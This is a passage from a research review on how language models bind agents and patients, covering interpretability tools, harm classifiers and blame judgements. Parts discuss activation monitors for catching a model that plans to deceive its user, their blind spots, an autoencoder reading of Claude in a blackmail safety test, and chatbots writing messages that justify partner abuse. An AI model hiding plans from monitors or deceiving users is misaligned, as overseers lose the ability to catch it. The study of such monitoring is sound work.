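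The edits may also have been too weak. As a check, Dawlah and colleagues swapped the lens vectors of two people, such as "doctor" and "nurse", which should have made the other person more likely as an answer. In all three models, the probability changed by only 0.0001 to 0.0048, below the 0.05 they required. Since the edits failed this check, their failure to turn an agent into a patient proves little. Similar swaps often worked for Gurnee and colleagues, who usually edited every token and a range of layers instead of a single layer.

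The second experiment removed the J-space part by deleting the ten most active lens directions from the vector. The researchers compared how much this impaired the model on two tasks, naming the agent and naming the person who matched a professional cue. If removal cut the model's log-odds by 50% on the first task and 10% on the second, the deficit specific to binding would be 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

| Model | Token | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Deficit | Deficit with random directions |
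|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Target | 79.0% | 76.8% | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Last | 79.0% | 79.2% | 0.000 | −0.007 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Target | 88.3% | 73.6% | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Last | 88.3% | 88.3% | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | Target | 99.0% | 74.0% | 0.275 | 0.006 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | Last | 99.0% | 99.1% | −0.001 | 0.000 |

In Gemma-3-27B-IT, unlike the other models, binding appeared to depend on the J-space. Removing the J-space part at the target's token clearly damaged binding, and two other versions of the lens gave similar results. The cause is uncertain, because this is the only one of the three models that the study lists as trained to follow instructions, and it is also larger than the other Gemma model. The J-space may contribute to binding without storing roles, for example by holding the identity of the person the model has to connect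 with the action.

Gemma-3-12B had almost the same deficit at the target's token, but Dawlah and colleagues do not count it because the two tasks were not equally difficult. They required accuracy on the tasks to be within 2 percentage points before any removal, but they do not seem to have applied this rule consistently. Accuracy before removal cannot depend on which token they edit later, yet for both Qwen and Gemma-3-12B they mark one token as failing the rule and the other as passing. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy on the second task was 92.0% after removal, which they describe as holding steady. If so, it started about 7 points below accuracy on the role task, and this model should have failed the rule too. Removal could therefore damage binding in two models, one or none.

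The probe results, the strongest part of the study, suggest that someone who reads only the J-space while a model processes a sentence will usually not learn who acted, even when that information is recorded elsewhere in the model. The researchers extend this to a model that plans to deceive its user, but their sentences were about doctors and passengers, not the model's own plans.

### Reading out whole propositions

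An alternative is to build a tool around the way models connect words. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, do this with the matching tags that Feng and Steinhardt had found. Their tool turns activations into statements such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy). It covers three predicates, and each pairs a name with a different kind of word:

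| Predicate | Second item | Example |
|---|---|---|
| LivesIn | Country | LivesIn(Carol, Italy) |
| WorksAs | Occupation | WorksAs(Carol, secretary) |
| LikesToEat | Food | LikesToEat(Carol, apples) |

One set of probes finds the names, countries, occupations and foods. Each probe has one direction per word and returns the word whose direction has the highest dot product with the activation, or no word if every dot product is below a threshold. A second measure then matches each country, occupation and food to a name.

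To construct that measure, the researchers gave the model a text about two people, such as Alice in Laos and Bob in Peru. They erased the difference between the two tags, so the model could only guess who lived where. They then calculated which small changes x at a name and y at a country would together make the right answers more likely. If F(x, y) is the average probability of the right answers, the matrix of these combined effects is

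H = ∂²F / ∂x∂y

The 50 strongest directions in H were enough to exchange the tags of two people. For two tokens s and t with activations zₛ and zₜ, the similarity of their tags is

d(s, t) = zₛᵀ U S² Uᵀ zₜ

where U contains the directions and S their strengths. The tool connects each country, occupation or food with the name that has the highest similarity.

Feng and colleagues used Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. They built the probes from simple English sentences and tested them on harder texts. The table compares the probes with asking the model directly. The score is the number of correct statements divided by the number of distinct statements in the true and predicted sets combined, so a perfect score is 1.

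| Text | Probes | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Short stories, with an instruction to answer the opposite | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Stories in Spanish, after training to give wrong answers in Spanish | 0.68 | 0.00 |

The last two results make the method attractive for safety, because the probes recovered most of what the text had said even when the model's answers became unreliable or completely wrong. But the probes found all six facts without adding a false one in only 55% of the ordinary short stories.

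However, the method cannot show who fills which role. It does not need to identify the predicate, because a country always means LivesIn and a food always means LikesToEat. In Struck(guard, nurse), both items are people, so their types don't show who struck whom. The similarity measure is also symmetric, so d(guard, nurse) always equals d(nurse, guard). It could only show that the guard and the nurse belong to the same event. An asymmetric measure might do better, since H itself treats names and attributes differently. The researchers leave role-filler binding to future work, and they found the similarity measure too noisy to clearly separate the second and third people in a text about three people.

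### Descriptions in sentences

A sentence can express roles directly, which is an advantage of natural language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One receives an activation and writes a description of a few hundred words. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. If h is the activation and ĥ the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

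‖h − ĥ‖²

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains why the method needs a second copy of the model. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly. Training instead rewards descriptions from which the second copy can accurately reconstruct the activation.

In a test version of Claude, the descriptions revealed that the model was treating an English-speaking user as a native Russian speaker, which helped the researchers find faulty training data. The descriptions have also contained complete thoughts about who is doing what. In a safety test that gave Claude Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, the model thought, according to one description, that the scenario was "designed to manipulate me".

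Whether such descriptions get the roles right is an open question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no test with role-reversed sentences, and Dawlah and colleagues suggest a comparison with this method as a next step. Known errors give reason for caution. The descriptions were more reliable about the theme of a text than about its details. For a text about Korean history, for example, one description named a historical source that the text did not mention. Who struck whom is also a detail, so a description could correctly report violence between a guard and a nurse but name the wrong attacker.

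Training may do little to correct that mistake, because reversing the roles changes some activations only slightly. In the earlier three-number example, the vectors for the two role-reversed sentences were (10, 3, 1) and (10, 3, −1). A description that reversed the roles would give a squared error of 4, while the vector's squared length is 110. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested explained 60% to 80% of the variation in activations, so the information about roles could easily be in the remaining 20% to 40%.

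*How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives a more extreme example with Qwen2.5-7B. An autoencoder whose training started from implausible descriptions reconstructed activations almost as well as usual, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A good reconstruction therefore does not show that a description is true. The model that writes the description may also guess who the attacker is based on what usually happens.

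Role-reversed pairs would reveal such guessing. Researchers could also edit a description. The second copy can turn the original and edited versions into vectors, and researchers can use the difference between them to steer the model. In one experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a reward for even numbers made Claude choose odd numbers more often. To test roles, researchers would change "the guard struck the nurse" to "the nurse struck the guard". If the model then said that the guard was hurt, the description probably captured information about roles that the model uses.

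The computation these tools require limits where companies can use them. An autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so running it on every token of a long conversation is impractical. The J-lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, so it can scan far more text. Gurnee and colleagues recommend it for flagging conversations for review but do not consider it sufficient on its own to detect dangerous plans.

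When a tool only selects conversations for closer inspection, it matters less that the tool doesn't show who is deceiving whom, because a reviewer can find out by reading the conversation. But if the model's plan never appears in the text, the reviewer has only the tool's output, so the omission matters much more.

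## Recognising harm when the words stay the same

How much a binding failure matters in practice depends on what a verdict about harm requires and on which cues existing detectors use.

### What a harm detector needs to represent

A detector must identify at least five things: the act, its agent, its patient, the interest that the act damages, and any circumstances that excuse it. Each row of this table changes one of these, or the agent and patient together, while keeping most of the words the same.

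| What changes | Message | Similar message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | The guard pushed the nurse | The guard thanked the nurse | Possible injury or none |
| Agent and patient | I struck the guard | The guard struck me | Admission or victim's report |
| Interest | The guard broke the nurse's arm | The guard broke the nurse's phone | Bodily safety or property |
| Circumstances | The nurse injected the guard at his request | The nurse injected the guard against his will | Consent or none |

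In *Machine Understanding of Harms*, Jebari and Greenberg (2026) suggest a way to make such a list more precise. They start from "thick" harm verbs such as "puncture", "crush" and "poison", which describe how something happens and imply that it is bad. An analyst, with help from a language model, breaks each verb down into the objects, properties, mechanisms and conditions that an autonomous system would have to track. For "poison", the list might include a substance, a living body, a way for the substance to enter the body, and a dose that damages health.

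This analysis shows which roles a system has to fill, but not who fills them. "The nurse poisoned the guard" and "the guard poisoned the nurse" would give the same list of roles, so the system still needs binding. The method also needs a harm verb to start from, and "I put something in her tea so she won't wake up" describes a poisoning without one.

### Flagging victims and missing attackers

A detector that only looks for alarming words flags victims' reports, which often contain such words, and misses attacks in mild language. If it counts alarming words, "He hit me and threatened to kill me" scores 3, and "I'll be waiting outside her house again tonight" scores 0. Any threshold low enough to flag the stalker's message also flags the victim's report.

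Both errors were common a few years ago. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) created *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short test cases for systems that detect hate speech. They included cases where someone quotes a hateful remark to criticise it, because staff at organisations that monitor online hate had told them that moderation systems flag people who do this. They tested two versions of BERT and two commercial systems, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows how often each was right.

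| Type of text | BERT, two versions | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred of a group | 88.6% and 90.7% | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Implied contempt, such as saying that a group belongs in a zoo | 71.4% and 61.4% | 85.0% | 0.0% |
| Condemning a hateful statement while quoting it | 26.6% and 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Telling someone to stop making such statements | 29.1% and 29.8% | 18.4% | 79.4% |

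Perspective caught almost all the open hatred but also flagged more than 80% of the objections to it. SiftNinja did better on the objections only because it flagged very little of anything. In the last two rows, the hateful words are someone else's and the writer opposes them, so a correct classification depends on who said what.

Current models have probably corrected most of this. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 0.953 to 0.966 for four recent models on the same test. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on hateful texts and on harmless ones. Even if the weakest model got every hateful text right, its accuracy on harmless texts was at least 2 × 0.953 − 1 = 0.906, which means at most about 110 errors on the 1,165 harmless texts. Even if all of these errors were on the 314 condemnations of hate, the model got about 65% of the condemnations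 right, compared with 17% for Perspective. However, the test has been public for years, so newer models may have seen it in training.

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, ran a more recent test of Tuteliq Detect that accounts for the writer's role. Tuteliq Detect is a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, recruitment of money launderers, manipulation, romance scams, gambling harm and bullying. The 2,332 test cases are in English, Ukrainian, and Ukrainian mixed with other languages. The service should flag a perpetrator's message and any report of ongoing harm, but not a victim's account of harm that has ended.

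| Writer | Should the service flag it? | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator | Yes | 95.1% of 814 |
| Victim of ongoing harm | Yes | 89.9% of 258 |
| Third party who reports ongoing harm | Yes | 63.6% of 107 |
| Victim of past harm | No | 0% of 126 |
| Someone who warns or educates others | No | 0% of 133 |

The service avoided the common mistake of flagging people who describe a past ordeal. Its main weakness was that it missed more than a third of reports from bystanders. Someone who writes "my friend's boyfriend keeps taking her wages" is neither agent nor patient, so the system has to identify both from the text.

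These results cannot show whether the service confuses attackers with victims. The service should flag both perpetrators and victims of ongoing harm, so a system that could not tell them apart would still score well. The texts in different rows also differ in much more than the roles.

The study has other limitations. Language models wrote all the cases, and recall fell to 67.9% on a small set from a model family not used elsewhere in the study. Tuzhykov also left out the service's settings for reports of harm, which might have helped with the bystanders. ImproveIT Solutions, which the vendor had engaged for the purpose, commissioned and paid for the study, though the vendor had no editorial control.

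Even a low rate of false alarms can affect many innocent people, because harmful messages are rare. If a share p of all messages is harmful, the share of flags that are correct is

correct flags = recall × p / (recall × p + false alarm rate × (1 − p))

In tests on manipulation in English, the service caught 92.5% of the harmful cases and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if one message in a hundred were harmful, only about 18% of its flags would be correct. The harmless cases were deliberately hard, so the service may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic.

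Mild wording also causes errors. Tuzhykov found a recall of 88.2% for subtle cases and 93.6% for open ones. Tuzhykov also cites an audit by Hartmann and colleagues, which found that five commercial moderation services missed implied hate and flagged people who spoke out against it.

*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which harmful or harmless reasons were added to instructions for robots. The physical task was the same with either reason, so only the stated purpose could reveal the harm. The robot model π0.5 completed about 95% to 97% of the tasks whether the reason was harmful or not. Safety classifiers that checked the instructions raised no false alarms, but they caught mostly blunt statements of harm. The harm was stated at three levels of explicitness, and at the two less explicit levels the robot completed the task without any warning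 in 66% to 97% of the harmful runs.

### Changing only the victim

The studies so far compare different texts, but a cleaner test keeps the harmful act the same and changes only who suffers it. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* did this by replacing the name of the targeted group in hateful sentences. The replacement changed the verdict for 10.5% of the sentence templates in the model Hy4, 6.2% in DeepSeek, 2.2% in GLM and 0.9% in MiniMax. The grammar and the roles stayed the same, so a model can correctly represent who is harmed and still judge the harm inconsistently because of who that is.

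A change in the patient's relationship to the agent can have a much larger effect. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) asked chatbots to write messages in which someone justifies abusing a woman digitally, such as by tracking her or threatening her online. They used 300 pairs of requests that differed only in a label such as "my wife" or "a stranger". ChatGPT 5.2 complied 4.4 times as often when the label described a partner, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 10.8 times as often. An answer that warned the user but still wrote the message counted as compliance.

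These ratios compare fairly rare events. In a larger test with 1,600 requests per model, ChatGPT complied with 8.9% and Claude with 3.4%. The researchers also drew the 300 pairs mainly from the kinds of request that a model had already complied with, so the ratios do not describe everyday use. But the larger test was balanced, and it shows the same pattern. ChatGPT complied with 15.3% of requests about a spouse or live-in partner, 19.1% about a long-term partner and 3.4% about a stranger. Claude complied with 30 of 320 requests about a spouse or live-in partner and one of 320 about a stranger.

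Four other systems refused less than 1% of requests, regardless of the relationship. Yet all six refused nearly every request when the researchers added a short preamble citing a European Union directive on violence against women. They could therefore treat the requests as harmful, but usually did so only when given a strong cue.

Confusion about roles is an unlikely explanation, because the requests made clear who was abusing whom. The label may instead have worked as a false excuse. Most of Claude's failures involved monitoring. Some couples agree to monitoring, but these requests described the woman's discomfort or resistance. The researchers ran these tests in December 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

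### Understanding the act without the harm

A refusal does not show whether a model has understood who would get hurt. Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, therefore tested understanding separately. They combined videos from the user's point of view with 2,902 harmful requests, like those an assistant in smart glasses might receive. Each model had to name the action the user wanted to take and identify who would suffer, how, and with what consequence.

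GPT-4.1 compared the answers with reference answers and scored the description of the harm out of five. A model counted as understanding a request if it got the action right and scored at least three for the harm. The table shows four of the nine models tested.

| Model | Action right | Harm right | Understood, bystander in view at risk | Understood, user at risk | Understood but helped anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
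| VITA-1.5 | 33.7% | 31.7% | 17.2% | 6.3% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 75.3% | 37.4% | 38.1% | 17.6% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.4% | 78.5% | 84.4% | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 94.5% | 86.9% | 92.4% | 65.0% | 9.9% |

Qwen2.5-Omni-3B identified the action twice as often as the harm, so a model can evidently identify what someone wants to do without recognising how it would affect the victim. However, the score does not separately measure what the model recognises about the victim. The five points are split among three parts, so at least one part must be worth less than two points, and a model could get that part wrong and still reach three.

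All nine models did worst when the user was at risk. In these requests the agent and the patient are often the same person, as when someone asks for help with a dangerous stunt. The models most often judged such requests harmless, perhaps because they treated the risk as the user's own choice. They were also worse at identifying the victim when the request described that person less explicitly.

Understanding a request made the models more likely to refuse it. Overall, they refused 50.2% of the requests they understood and 24.4% of the others. VITA-1.5 refused about 26% of all requests, mostly without understanding them. Researchers therefore cannot use refusals to measure binding. A model may refuse to help someone attack a nurse because it is reacting to the word "attack", or it may help even though it has correctly represented the nurse as the victim.

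### Harm to the model and harm to others

Activations may show whether a model distinguishes between victims even when its answers do not. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a direction that represents pain in 25 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used 200 sentences. Half described pain, including grief and humiliation, and half described related things such as fear, anger and harmless bodily sensations. At each layer, they calculated

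pain direction = average activation for pain − average activation for the rest

They then removed the strongest patterns of variation among the sentences without pain. The direction that remained represents what the painful situations have in common, but it does not show that the models feel anything.

To find out whose pain the direction reflects, the researchers measured how far the activations pointed along it just before the model's reply in 420 short conversations. They expressed the result in standard deviations from that model's average. Conversations scored +0.43 when the user insulted or mistreated the model, −0.35 when they were neutral, and −0.60 when the user described their own suffering. Mistreatment of the model scored higher than the user's suffering in all 25 models.

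These conversations use different words, so the researchers also rewrote 60 of them to turn the insults on the speaker. "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot", which keeps the user as the agent but changes the patient from the model to the user. The average score fell by 0.39 to 0.51, depending on the kind of insult. This removed about half the difference between insulting and neutral conversations.

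Other tests changed the speaker or put the lines into a story. The table compares these tests with a bag-of-concepts pain direction built from averages of word vectors.

| Test | Harm to the listener | Speaker's own suffering | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| User speaks to the model | +0.43 | −0.60 | 1.03 |
| Assistant speaks to the user | +0.46 | −0.52 | 0.98 |
| One character speaks to another in the user's book | +0.24 | −0.30 | 0.55 |
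| Averages of word vectors, four kinds | +0.04 to +0.18 | −0.12 to +0.48 | −0.44 to +0.30 |

The bag of concepts could not reproduce the gap, so the models must use more than the words in a conversation. But the direction does not seem to mean "the model is the victim". If it did, the harm score should have fallen when the assistant insulted the user, yet it stayed high when the researchers measured it just before the user's reply.

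One explanation is that the direction represents harm to whoever speaks next, which Tagliabue and colleagues consider possible but not settled. The standardised scores also hide some of the change. In the models' original units, swapping the speakers reduced the gap to 77% of its size in the typical model, and the fictional setting reduced it to 22%.

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, made a more direct comparison in three of the same models. Ferrara quoted each of 20 insults and threats in three settings: addressed by the user to the assistant, about to be said to a coworker, and said to the user by their partner. Each result was compared with neutral requests in the same setting, to cancel out the effect of the setting's own words.

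The table shows how many standard deviations higher the harmful sentences scored than the neutral ones. The direction was built from the late layer, and Tagliabue and colleagues had compared their conversations at the middle layer.

| Model | Late layer: assistant | Late layer: coworker | Late layer: user | Middle layer: assistant | Middle layer: coworker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 8.5 | 6.6 | 6.16 | 5.98 |
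| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.7 | 24.8 | 15.8 | 5.85 | 4.50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.1 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 3.61 | 3.60 |

In the late layer, harm to the assistant scored lowest in all three models. In the middle layer, it scored higher than harm to the user in all three, but it scored clearly higher than harm to the coworker only in Qwen2.5-7B. Harm to the assistant was clearly highest in 3 of 32 layers in Llama, 6 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 15 of 64 in the larger Qwen model.

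Both studies found that the direction responds to harm aimed at the model and that its response depends partly on whose pain a text describes. Ferrara found that first-person pain scored about twice as high as third-person pain. Their findings differ on harm to other people. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the direction does not respond to the user's suffering, whereas Ferrara found a strong response to insults against the user and the coworker.

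The difference in layers explains only part of this, because the coworker scored as high as the assistant in two of the three middle layers. The conversations also differed in content. Ferrara's sentences all contain an attack, whereas a user who describes a broken arm is suffering, but the text describes no attack. The direction may therefore respond both to attacks in general and to harm against the next speaker.

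Neither study swaps the agent and the patient while keeping everything else the same. Ferrara's third setting also changes the agent from the user to a partner, and each setting had only one wording. An alarm built on this direction would also go off for insults against other people, and in late layers it would respond more strongly to those than to insults against the model.

The direction does affect behaviour. When Ferrara added it to the activations of Qwen2.5-32B, the model chose to delete a user's photographs instead of switching on a lamp in 80% to 83% of trials, compared with 16% to 29% when a sadness direction was added. But this does not show that the model uses the direction to identify who is being harmed.

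### Moral content or the word "morally"

A detector might also rely on parts of a model that seem to represent right and wrong. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) examined whether such parts respond to moral content, to any kind of judgement, or only to a cue word. The study used 14 models and 227 pairs of phrases. In one pair, the model had to complete "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" and the same phrase with "Mocking" in place of "Comforting". Other pairs concerned prudence, manners, or the quality of someone's work or evidence, and some involved no judgement of anyone's conduct.

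The researchers used activation patching on one attention head at a time, from the better version of each pair to the worse one. If e(i, h) is the change in the answer that head h causes for pair i, its share of the total effect is

share(i, h) = |e(i, h)| / Σ |e(i, h′)|

where the sum runs over all heads in the model. In each model they had already picked ten heads that seemed to matter for moral answers. These heads had the same share for moral pairs as for the other kinds of norm, with a ratio of 1.00. Without the word "morally", the ratio was 0.90. The heads therefore help the model judge a theft, a risky shortcut and a rude remark alike.

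The same heads were also important when something good or bad simply happened to a person. On 58 such pairs, their share was the same as for judgements of conduct, as long as the prompt did not contain "morally". So they may respond similarly when a branch hits the nurse and when the guard does. A detector that relied only on these heads would detect that something bad had happened but might not distinguish an accident from an attack.

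The features that Liga and colleagues found with sparse autoencoders depended much more on the cue word. In one small Llama model, the average activation of the supposedly moral features fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when "typically" replaced "morally" at the end of moral prompts. It rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when "morally" was added to neutral prompts, such as ones about the weather. A safety tool that monitored these features would mostly detect the word "morally", which attackers rarely use.

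The models had information about which kind of norm a phrase involved. When asked to categorise a phrase, they favoured the same category as human raters 81% to 92% of the time. But removing the direction for the relevant norm from one layer, or replacing it with the direction for another norm, weakened moral verdicts by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested.

### The missing test

No published test appears to score current safety classifiers on harmful text before and after swapping its agent and patient. Contrasting pairs in existing data usually differ in some other way. More than 231,000 training records for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open-weight safety classifier, belong to such pairs. The harmless counterparts change the purpose of a request in one of nine ways, such as making it historical, legal or journalistic, but none of the nine swaps who harms whom.

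Even when data has explicit attackers and victims, a classifier can avoid working out who did what to whom. *ConVAWG* (2026) generates dialogues about violence against women and girls, and one step adds toxic language to the perpetrator's messages but leaves the victim's unchanged. A classifier could identify the perpetrator from tone alone. It might fail when the abuser is polite or the victim swears at her attacker.

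The link between binding failures and missed harm is an inference. Some models confuse agents and patients, and some judgements about harm depend on these roles. But confusing them causes an error only if the classifier lacks other cues, and most real messages contain some. For example, "I'm scared" suggests that the writer is a victim, and "she had it coming" suggests that the writer is an attacker. Binding failures should cause the most errors in short messages without such cues.

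A suitable test could use four messages:

| Message | Writer's role |
|---|---|
| I struck the guard | Attacker |
| The guard was struck by me | Attacker |
| The guard struck me | Victim |
| I was struck by the guard | Victim |

The classifier would have to identify whether the writer was the attacker or the victim. A classifier that treats the subject as the agent would get both active sentences right and both passive ones wrong. If the only label is "violence", however, a classifier should give all four messages the same score.

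Testing the model on the same four messages with "thanked" instead of "struck" would help find the cause of any errors. If it confuses the roles with both verbs, it probably has a problem with binding. If it identifies the roles correctly with "thanked" but not with "struck", the violent verb is probably overriding role information that the model can otherwise use.

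## Assigning responsibility and blame

Knowing that the guard struck the nurse is not enough to determine how much the guard is to blame, because semantic roles do not specify intentions or excuses. Sometimes the person most to blame is not the agent, for example if a supervisor ordered the attack.

A model can therefore reach a wrong verdict through a binding error, where it attaches an act, an intention or a piece of knowledge to the wrong person, or through an error of judgement, where it attaches these correctly but weighs them badly. Training on role-reversed pairs might correct binding errors but would do little for errors of judgement.

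### Two theories of blame

The theory of dyadic morality, which the psychologist Kurt Gray developed with colleagues, explains moral judgement in terms of an agent and a patient. *The Blame Game* (Xi and Singh, 2023) summarises it as the view that people blame an agent whose behaviour damages a vulnerable patient.

This theory concerns how people see the participants, which can differ from the roles in the sentence. In "the nurse struck the guard", the nurse is the agent, but a reader who thinks of nurses as vulnerable may still see the nurse mainly as someone who suffers. Gray and Wegner found that being seen as a victim can help someone escape blame, while being seen as a hero may attract it.

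The main objection is that people also condemn acts that seem to harm nobody. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues asked people about a family that eats its dog after a car has killed it, and many called this wrong. Gray and colleagues reply that condemnation depends on perceived harm, and that people do perceive harm in such cases. In their experiments, people saw victims in supposedly harmless wrongs, especially when they had to answer quickly, which suggests that they did not simply invent the victims afterwards to justify their verdict. But the reply makes the theory harder to test, because almost any act can seem harmful to somebody. The dispute matters little for assaults, which have an obvious victim.

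*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) summarises the path model of blame developed by Bertram Malle and colleagues. In this model, people first ask whether someone caused an event, and then whether that person acted intentionally. If the act was intentional, they consider the person's reasons. If it was not, they ask whether the person was obliged to prevent the outcome and able to do so. New information can move the judgement from one path to the other.

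| What happened | What decides the blame | Likely blame |
|---|---|---|
| The guard struck the nurse out of anger | Reasons | High |
| The guard struck the nurse to escape being strangled | Reasons | Little or none |
| The guard swung an arm in a crowded corridor and hit the nurse | Obligation and ability to prevent it | Some |
| The guard had a first, unexpected seizure and hit the nurse | Ability to prevent it | None |

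If a model confuses the guard with the nurse at the start, it can do everything else correctly and still blame the victim. Binding also matters at the later steps, because intentions, reasons and obligations belong to particular people. For example, a model could correctly represent who struck whom but not which of them had been strangling the other.

### How wording shifts blame

"The nurse was struck by the guard" names the guard but makes the nurse the subject, and the shorter "The nurse was struck" leaves the guard out. If most sentences in a report take the shorter form, the nurse is the only person whose behaviour a reader can examine.

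Langen (2022), in *The Impact of the #MeToo Movement on Language at Court*, describes four experiments on how such choices affect people:

- Niemi and Young (2016) wrote fictional reports of rape in which either the victim or the perpetrator was the subject of about 75% of the sentences. Readers were more likely to shift some responsibility to the victim when the victim was usually the subject.
- Strickland and colleagues (2014) used sentences that left open who had acted intentionally. People attributed more intention to the subject than to the object.
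- Henley and colleagues (1995) wrote news reports about violence against women in the active or the passive voice. Men rated the perpetrator as more responsible after reading the active version, but women did not.
- Bohner (2001) asked people to describe a video of a rape. Those who mainly used the passive, with the victim as subject, tended to hold the victim more responsible.

The last result is only a correlation, and people may have preferred the passive because they already blamed the victim. In the other three experiments the researchers chose the wording, so these are better evidence that wording affects judgement. As Langen describes them, however, none compared passives that name the attacker with passives that do not, so they cannot show how much leaving out the attacker adds to the effect of the passive.

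Langen also measured how often the victim was the grammatical subject in 43,088 opinions from American appellate courts, to find out whether the #MeToo movement had changed their language, and found no clear change. However, the measure counts "the victim was struck" and "the victim struck the appellant" alike, because the victim is the subject of both, even though the victim is the agent only in the second.

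Xi and Singh avoided this problem by using software that labels agents and patients. They analysed 32,696 posts from a Reddit forum called "Am I The Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask readers who was in the wrong. The odds that readers blamed the author were 1.93 times as high for each unit increase in how often the post described the author as an agent, and 0.53 times as high for each unit increase in how often it described the author as a patient. This fits the dyadic theory, but it does not show that the wording caused the verdicts, because authors who did more of the damage would also appear more often as agents.

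To test whether wording shifts a model's verdicts, researchers could write reports that first state that the guard attacked the nurse, then continue in the active voice, in the passive with "by the guard", or in the passive without it. If the model always identifies the guard as the attacker but assigns the guard less blame after passives, the wording has affected its judgement. If it identifies the nurse as the attacker after passives, the wording has caused a binding error.

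### When exchanging roles does not exchange blame

Experiments with people show that it can be misleading to test a model by exchanging two participants and checking whether the blame moves with the roles. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave people in the UK and the US a story about a human and an AI system, in which one gave an instruction and the other hacked bank accounts. In some versions the instruction was to hack the accounts, and in others it was only to make money, so the hacking was the executor's own idea. The researchers then exchanged the human and the AI system. The table gives the average blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

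| Instruction | Who gave it | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack bank accounts | Human | 87 | 47 |
| Hack bank accounts | AI system | 87 | 57 |
| Make money | Human | 50 | 74 |
| Make money | AI system | 26 for the AI system's instruction, 94 for the human's hack | |

In the first two versions, the human got the same score in either position. The last two versions show that participants did consider who did what, because the human's score rose from 50 for giving the instruction to 94 for choosing to hack. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people blame an AI system less than a human for following an order because they see it as less autonomous.

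A model could perfectly distinguish who acted from who was acted on and still judge a human and a machine, or a guard and a nurse, by different standards. A role-reversal test of blame should therefore also include two participants of the same kind, such as two guards identified only by name.

### How far models agree with experts

Yu and colleagues compared 32 language models with two experts in social psychology. Their test has 7,639 questions, some about stories written for the test and others about rewritten Reddit posts. In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to shell. The platoon leader and a soldier know that workers are inside one of them, but the general does not. The platoon leader orders a strike on that building, and the workers are injured. The models had to rate each person's responsibility or blame as high, medium, low or none.

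The best model tested, Grok-4.3, gave the same answer as the experts 58% of the time. Yu and colleagues kept only the 86.8% of the original questions on which the experts agreed with each other. They tested only smaller models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the strongest current models may do better.

Exact agreement doesn't show whether a model blamed the wrong person or only chose the wrong level. For the stories with several people, the researchers therefore also compared the order in which models and experts ranked them. Here is an invented example for the shelling:

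| Judge | General | Platoon leader | Soldier | Exact matches | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Low | High | Medium | | |
| Model A | None | Medium | Low | 0 of 3 | 1 |
| Model B | High | Low | Medium | 1 of 3 | −1 |

Model A ranks everyone correctly, although it assigns too little blame. Model B has more exact matches, but it blames the general most and the platoon leader least. In the actual results, Grok-4.3 had an average rank correlation of 0.70 for blame, while several of the smallest models were close to zero.

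A poor ranking still has two possible explanations. Model B may have attached the knowledge about the workers to the general, which is a binding error, or it may assign the most blame to commanders in every case. Asking "Who knew there were workers inside?" would help tell these apart.

Probes offer some evidence for errors of judgement. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe identified with nearly 90% accuracy whether the person had acted intentionally, but with the same kind of prompt, the model matched the experts' level of blame only 36% of the time. Adding the intention direction to the activations tended to raise the blame in all five models tested this way, and subtracting it tended to lower the blame. These models therefore seem to have information about intention and to use it, but often still disagree with the experts about blame.

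However, the probes read the activations after the model had written out its reasoning, which may already have stated that the act was intentional. The probes for obligation could also succeed by detecting that someone was a supervisor or a parent, because a person's role in the stories determined whether they had a duty to prevent harm.

Listing the relevant factors in the prompt did not reliably help. With intention, obligation and three other factors listed, Kimi-K2.5's agreement on blame rose from 51% to 58%, but Grok-4.3's agreement on responsibility fell from 56% to 54%. Failure to consider these factors therefore explains at most part of the disagreement.

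### The same conflict from another point of view

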